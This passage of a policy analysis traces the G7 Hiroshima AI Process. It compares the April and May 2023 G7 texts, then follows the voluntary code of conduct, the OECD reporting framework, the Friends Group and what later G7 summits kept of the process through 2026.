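Credit for the process is also shared. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* (2024), Kishida said, "I launched the Hiroshima AI Process." CSIS's *In Conversation with Yoichi Iida* (2024), an event notice that acknowledges Japanese government funding, credits the G7's Digital and Technology Working Group with driving the launch. Iida, the communications ministry official, led that group in 2023. Both accounts can be right. On 30 April, the ministers had already planned further G7 talks on generative AI, and Kishida gave those talks a name and the leaders' authority.

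### What changed between April and May

The leaders kept several of the ministers' phrases word for word, including the call for "interoperability between AI governance frameworks". The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Taking stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Further talks | "We plan to convene future G7 discussions" | An order to ministers, with a name, a working group and a year-end date |
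| Writing technical standards | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| What may vary between members | "like-minded approaches and policy instruments" | "approaches and policy instruments" |
| Standards and the law | No equivalent | "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| False information | "disinformation, including foreign information manipulation" | "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation" |
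| Character of AI rules | "risk-based and forward-looking" | Not in paragraph 38 |
| OECD AI Principles | Named four times | Not in paragraph 38 |
| Action plan on interoperability | "endorse" | "welcome" |

Nobody has explained these edits in public. Ono, Kihara and Kishida all described the outcome without discussing the wording, and no American, British or Canadian official appears to have described the drafting. No draft of paragraph 38 seems to have leaked, so it is unclear whether the sherpas, the digital officials or the leaders' offices made the changes. Any attempt to link an edit to a member therefore has to rely on what that member was known to want.

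The inference is easiest for the first two rows, which suit Japan. Matsumoto had said in Takasaki that it was urgent to discuss generative AI. Japan's Cabinet Office had already translated "in the near term" with a word closer to "urgently" in its Japanese summary of the April declaration, so "immediately" matched the urgency of the Japanese. A named process with a date also gave Kishida a result to show from his own summit. The EU could accept this, despite reportedly preferring to treat talks on rules as a long-term goal, because the leaders had asked for discussions, not rules.

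The phrase "respectful of legally binding frameworks" fits the EU best, and Canada next, since both were writing AI laws. If the Yomiuri was right about European fears in Takasaki, the phrase addresses them directly. It is the strongest evidence of European influence on the leaders' text, but it is circumstantial.

The deletion of "private sector-led" supports the same reading. The United States has traditionally left technical standards to industry, while the EU asks its standards bodies to write standards that support its legislation, as it planned to do for the AI Act. The deleted wording was therefore closer to American practice. The leaders kept companies in the process but did not say who leads it. This looks like a concession by Washington, or at least by whoever had wanted the words in April, unless the drafters were merely shortening the sentence.

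The removal of "like-minded" is harder to interpret. The ministers had acknowledged that "like-minded approaches" may vary, which is close to a contradiction, and an editor might have cut the adjective for that reason alone. Without it, the leaders admitted more openly that their approaches differed. Those differences were becoming more concrete, since Tempo's *G7 Calls for Adoption of International Technical Standards for AI* (2023) reported that the EU had "inched closer" that month to passing its AI law.

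The ministers had treated disinformation as the general problem and foreign manipulation as one case of it. The leaders reversed the two, which changed the subject of the talks by leaving out domestic falsehoods. This would suit governments that are nervous about policing their own citizens' speech, as most are. It also matches the vocabulary of foreign and security policy, a field that sherpas come from more often than digital ministers do.

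The leaders also left out some of the ministers' explanations. In April the ministers had explained that by "tools for trustworthy AI" they meant regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and assurance techniques, which are ways of checking that a system does what its developer promises. Habuka's broad reading of "tools" in the communiqué makes more sense given that list. The ministers had also opposed the use of AI to suppress freedom of expression. Paragraph 38 has no direct counterpart to that statement, although the leaders condemned the use of digital technologies to infringe human rights in paragraph 39.

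The call for "risk-based" rules and the reference to the OECD AI Principles were probably left out to save space. The ministers had given AI about a dozen paragraphs, and the sherpas had to reduce them to part of one in a communiqué that Japan already thought too long. Dropping "risk-based" is unlikely to have been a victory for either side, because the EU had built its draft law around levels of risk, and governments that preferred light regulation liked the term because it implied leaving most AI alone. All seven countries had endorsed the OECD principles, so none had an obvious reason to remove them.

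## How the text was received and what came of it

Most people who heard about the AI passage got it from short news stories on the day Zelensky reached Hiroshima, and reporters emphasized different parts of it. A Reuters story carried by Tempo opened with the call for international technical standards and didn't mention the Hiroshima AI process until the sixth paragraph. RTÉ mentioned technical standards only in its headline. Its story reported that the leaders wanted an urgent assessment of generative AI, talks that year on its "responsible" use, and a working group on issues "from copyright to disinformation". RTÉ's focus was the better choice, since the leaders had only encouraged technical standards but had ordered ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process.

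Reuters also quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. On 19 May, a day before the communiqué came out, she said that "we" wanted AI systems to be "accurate, reliable, safe, and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". This fits the EU's draft law better than it fits paragraph 38, because the law would cover foreign developers who sold in Europe, while the G7 leaders had agreed no requirements for anyone. *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*, a trade-press article from Global Government Forum, includes the same quotation but wrongly reports that the EU had passed its AI Act in March.

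Paragraph 38 contained no specific requests for AI developers, so they had little to respond to in May. They responded after October, when there was a code of conduct they could choose to adopt. Most governments outside the G7 also responded later, when they decided whether to join a group that Japan launched in 2024.

### Habuka's analysis and the critics

Habuka's commentary for CSIS, the closest early reading of the text, is ambivalent. Habuka expects the leaders' consensus to have "a big impact" on how people develop and operate AI around the world. But with the members' rules unharmonised and the link between standards and regulation left open, Habuka finds it "not entirely clear" how the members might cooperate beyond existing national policies and partnerships.

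Habuka also warns that "risk-based", a term the ministers used in Takasaki and the leaders left out, means different things in the EU and the United States. The EU's draft law sorted AI systems into four classes according to their purpose and who used them. Social scoring by governments was unacceptable, for example, and systems in critical infrastructure were high-risk. The American framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has an organisation assess each system by how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. An infrastructure operator could find its system fairly safe under the American method and still face the full set of European duties. Habuka suspects the two meanings share little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate, in which case the leaders lost very little by dropping the term.

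Some people wanted much more than paragraph 38 offered. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop, Global Government Forum reported. Neither the letter nor Sherman was addressing the G7, but his objection applies to any strict rule that seven like-minded countries might adopt alone.

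After the 2026 summit, Bitter (2026) pointed out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the G7's framework for dealing with AI companies excludes China altogether, and called its claim to universal legitimacy an unanswered question. The G7 has answered this kind of criticism in two ways. It has argued that a small group can move fast, and in December 2023 the leaders wrote that the Hiroshima process "shows that we can act quickly". It has also reached out to countries beyond the G7, as the leaders ordered in October 2023. This outreach has since brought in dozens of governments, but most joined after the G7 had finished writing the code, and it has not addressed China's exclusion.

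### From discussions to a code of conduct

The leaders had asked their ministers only to set up a process for discussions. On 7 September 2023, the G7's digital ministers went further by committing to write guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They also endorsed a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which the OECD had drafted over the summer.

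The September statement suggests ten things the principles might cover. Developers would take safety measures and consider risks to society before releasing a system, and look for vulnerabilities afterwards. They would publish what their models can and cannot do, disclose their plans for managing risk, and share information with governments and researchers. Security would include protection against insiders. Other suggestions cover watermarks on AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, and technical standards.

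This list was much more specific than anything in paragraph 38, but the ministers kept the flexibility the leaders had allowed. Jurisdictions could apply the principles through legal frameworks, voluntary commitments or a mixture. On standards, the ministers suggested only that developers help write them and align with them. They did not answer Habuka's question about what legal effect a standard has in each country.

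On 30 October the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed the finished principles and code and called on developers to commit to them, but the members did not promise to require anything of the companies. The leaders also told their ministers to produce a comprehensive policy framework and a work plan by the end of the year, and to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society, including in developing countries.

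The digital ministers agreed both documents on 1 December. Five days later the G7 leaders endorsed them in an online meeting mostly about Ukraine and the Middle East, and called the result "the first successful international framework" of its kind (G7, 2023). In the same section of their statement they repeated, almost word for word, that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members".

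The ministers did everything the G7 leaders had told them to do in May, and did it early under any reading of the deadline. The order was easy to satisfy, because a few meetings would have been enough. The code of conduct is more impressive, because nobody had told the ministers to write one, but it is voluntary for the companies it addresses.

### What each of the five themes received

The G7 made the most progress on governance. Most of the September suggestions concern how developers should run themselves, and the code gave the G7 a common list of practices to ask of them.

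Copyright fared worst, at least relative to its press coverage. In September the ministers said they would "continue to consider" intellectual property. The final code has an eleventh action, absent from the September list, on data quality and on protecting personal data and intellectual property. The action encourages safeguards but does not address the main dispute, which is whether a developer needs permission, or has to pay, to train a model on someone's work. The reporting questionnaire that followed had no separate section on copyright.

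To improve transparency, the ministers wanted developers to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to develop watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The later reporting system builds on transparency more than on any other theme, since its whole purpose is to get companies to describe publicly what they do.

The response to foreign information manipulation was mainly research. The ministers planned projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO on identifying AI-enabled disinformation, and welcomed a "Global Challenge" on trust due to start later in 2023. They also returned to the word order they had used in Takasaki, "mis/disinformation including foreign information manipulation", which again covered domestic falsehoods. The work continued in 2026, when the G7's digital ministers planned further talks on detecting synthetic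 content and France was building an open-source tool that combines several detectors.

The ministers dealt with developers first and turned to responsible use last, in the December framework. It extended the principles to everyone involved with advanced AI, including users, and added a principle about using it responsibly. But the code of conduct still addresses only developers.

### Why the 94 per cent score is about something else

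Hazra, Bisagni and their colleagues at the G7 Research Group gave a digital score of 94 per cent to the promise in paragraph 39 to "increase trust across our digital ecosystem" and counter authoritarian approaches. The score did not cover the Hiroshima AI process.

The assessors gave each of the eight members +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. Seven got +1 and Italy got 0, for an average of 0.875, or 94% when the −1 to +1 scale is converted to a percentage. Full marks required strong action on both trust and authoritarian influence. The assessors' examples of such action included prosecuting cybercrime, teaching people about data protection and funding access to free information, so a government could earn full marks without doing anything about generative AI.

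The definitions fit the AI mandate even less well. The assessors took "increase" to mean building on an earlier commitment and excluded "new and unique efforts and initiatives", which would seem to include a newly created ministerial process. They weren't strict about this, since Canada's evidence includes its part in the G7 leaders' December statement on AI, along with a cybersecurity certificate for defence suppliers and a law making online platforms pay for news. So the AI process contributed a little to one member's score, but the total could easily have been the same if the ministers had never met.

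### Who reports under the code

After 2023, the main question was whether anyone followed the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's ministers considered monitoring it. Their working group then asked the OECD to design a way to do so, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to everyone on 7 February 2025.

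An organisation fills in the form itself, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to a guide by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the questions come in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency reports on advanced systems
- governance and handling of incidents
- marking content and tracing its origin
- research on safety and social risks
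- benefits to people and the world

According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or a certificate. Readers can see what a company says about its practices and compare it with what other companies say.

Nineteen organisations filed reports in time for the first publication in April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, seven large Japanese companies, and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory. Amazon had pledged to take part in the first round but was not on the list. A twentieth report arrived by June. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the twenty reports for the OECD, comparing how the organisations identify and manage risk.

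The number of reports grew slowly after that, reaching 25 by May 2026. Later that month the OECD (2026) introduced a second version, with separate questions for those who develop models, those who build applications and those who deploy them. It also replaced much of the free text with multiple choice, which makes reports easier to write and compare but probably less revealing. More than fifty organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and many small French firms. Google and Anthropic were not among them, though both had reported in 2025 and could do so again without pledging.

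By 2 October 2026 the OECD had published 31 reports under the new version, according to a Japanese news article, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026). At least twenty pledges had therefore not yet produced a published report, a month after the cut-off for the OECD's next review. Akinai also notes that the number of Japanese companies was still seven, so all the growth had come from abroad.

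This is a respectable turnout for a voluntary scheme, and it includes several of the companies whose models matter most. But it is weak evidence that the code has changed anyone's behaviour, because a company that already published safety evaluations could file a report describing its existing practice.

### The Friends Group

Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris in May 2024. Countries join by supporting the "spirit" of the process. Nordot (2024) reported that Kishida pledged to take the lead, through this group, in formulating global regulations on generative AI, which again went beyond what its members had agreed to. Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam were among those that joined in the first year. In February 2025 Japan added a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations, with sixteen initial members, according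 to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. Civil society also joined the community. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, calls itself one of the first members in its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

The group had 66 members when it met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Of these, 34 attended, and Brazil came as an observer. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*, the opening message came from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had presented Japan's AI principles in Takamatsu ten years earlier as communications minister.

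The meeting produced an action plan, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes as voluntary throughout. It consists largely of workshops, seminars, training courses and websites. New items include a World Bank academy to teach AI skills and a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, run by the European nonprofit SaferAI. Many of the company entries describe things the companies already did. For instance, Autodesk lists the transparency cards it has published, and Anthropic lists its existing policies and reports.

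Interoperability, the word that had settled the argument in Takasaki, has one line in the plan. Volunteers will compare the Hiroshima process with their own governance frameworks, or compare two other frameworks. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's digital regulator and Fayston Preparatory School lead this work. The project is worthwhile, but much more modest than an effort by the G7's larger members to work out how the EU's law and American practice might fit together.

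Recruitment has continued. Akinai counted 70 countries and regions in August 2026 and 52 partners in October. Akinai doubts that wider membership by itself will lead to more reporting, and the figures so far support this doubt, since a government can be a friend of the process even if no company in its country has filed a report.

### What later summits kept

At the Italian summit in June 2024, the G7 leaders welcomed their ministers' work on the Hiroshima AI Process and on the reporting framework, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

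The emphasis changed a year later at Kananaskis, Canada. The G7 (2025) leaders issued a separate statement on AI, which they had not done at Hiroshima, and devoted it to prosperity: getting small businesses and public services to use AI, and finding the energy to run it. They promised to raise awareness of the reporting framework and named the Friends Group as one channel for helping poorer countries. But the stated goal changed from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the December 2023 wording that the Friends Group still uses, to "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". Neither "interoperability" nor "democratic values" appears in the Kananaskis statement.

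In 2026 France held the presidency, and AI was a major topic at the Evian summit in June. Euronews (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies joined the leaders there. In a paragraph on frontier AI (the most capable models) in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders give tasks to finance ministers, central bankers and cybersecurity experts but do not mention Hiroshima. Bitter also reports that the leaders agreed in Evian to "common standards" in methods for assessing AI models, which negotiators had left out of the Takasaki declaration.

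The digital ministers have kept the Hiroshima name in use. In Paris on 29 May 2026, they acknowledged the process and commended the revised reporting framework (G7, 2026). On 20 October they met online to discuss the security of frontier models, and France issued a chair's statement that builds partly on the Hiroshima process. The statement covers risks well beyond the five themes of 2023. Akinai's account lists unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed what developers could do about such risks before and after releasing a model, and the statement names the reporting framework among the existing work to draw on. They also considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy channels, but did not decide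 to create one.
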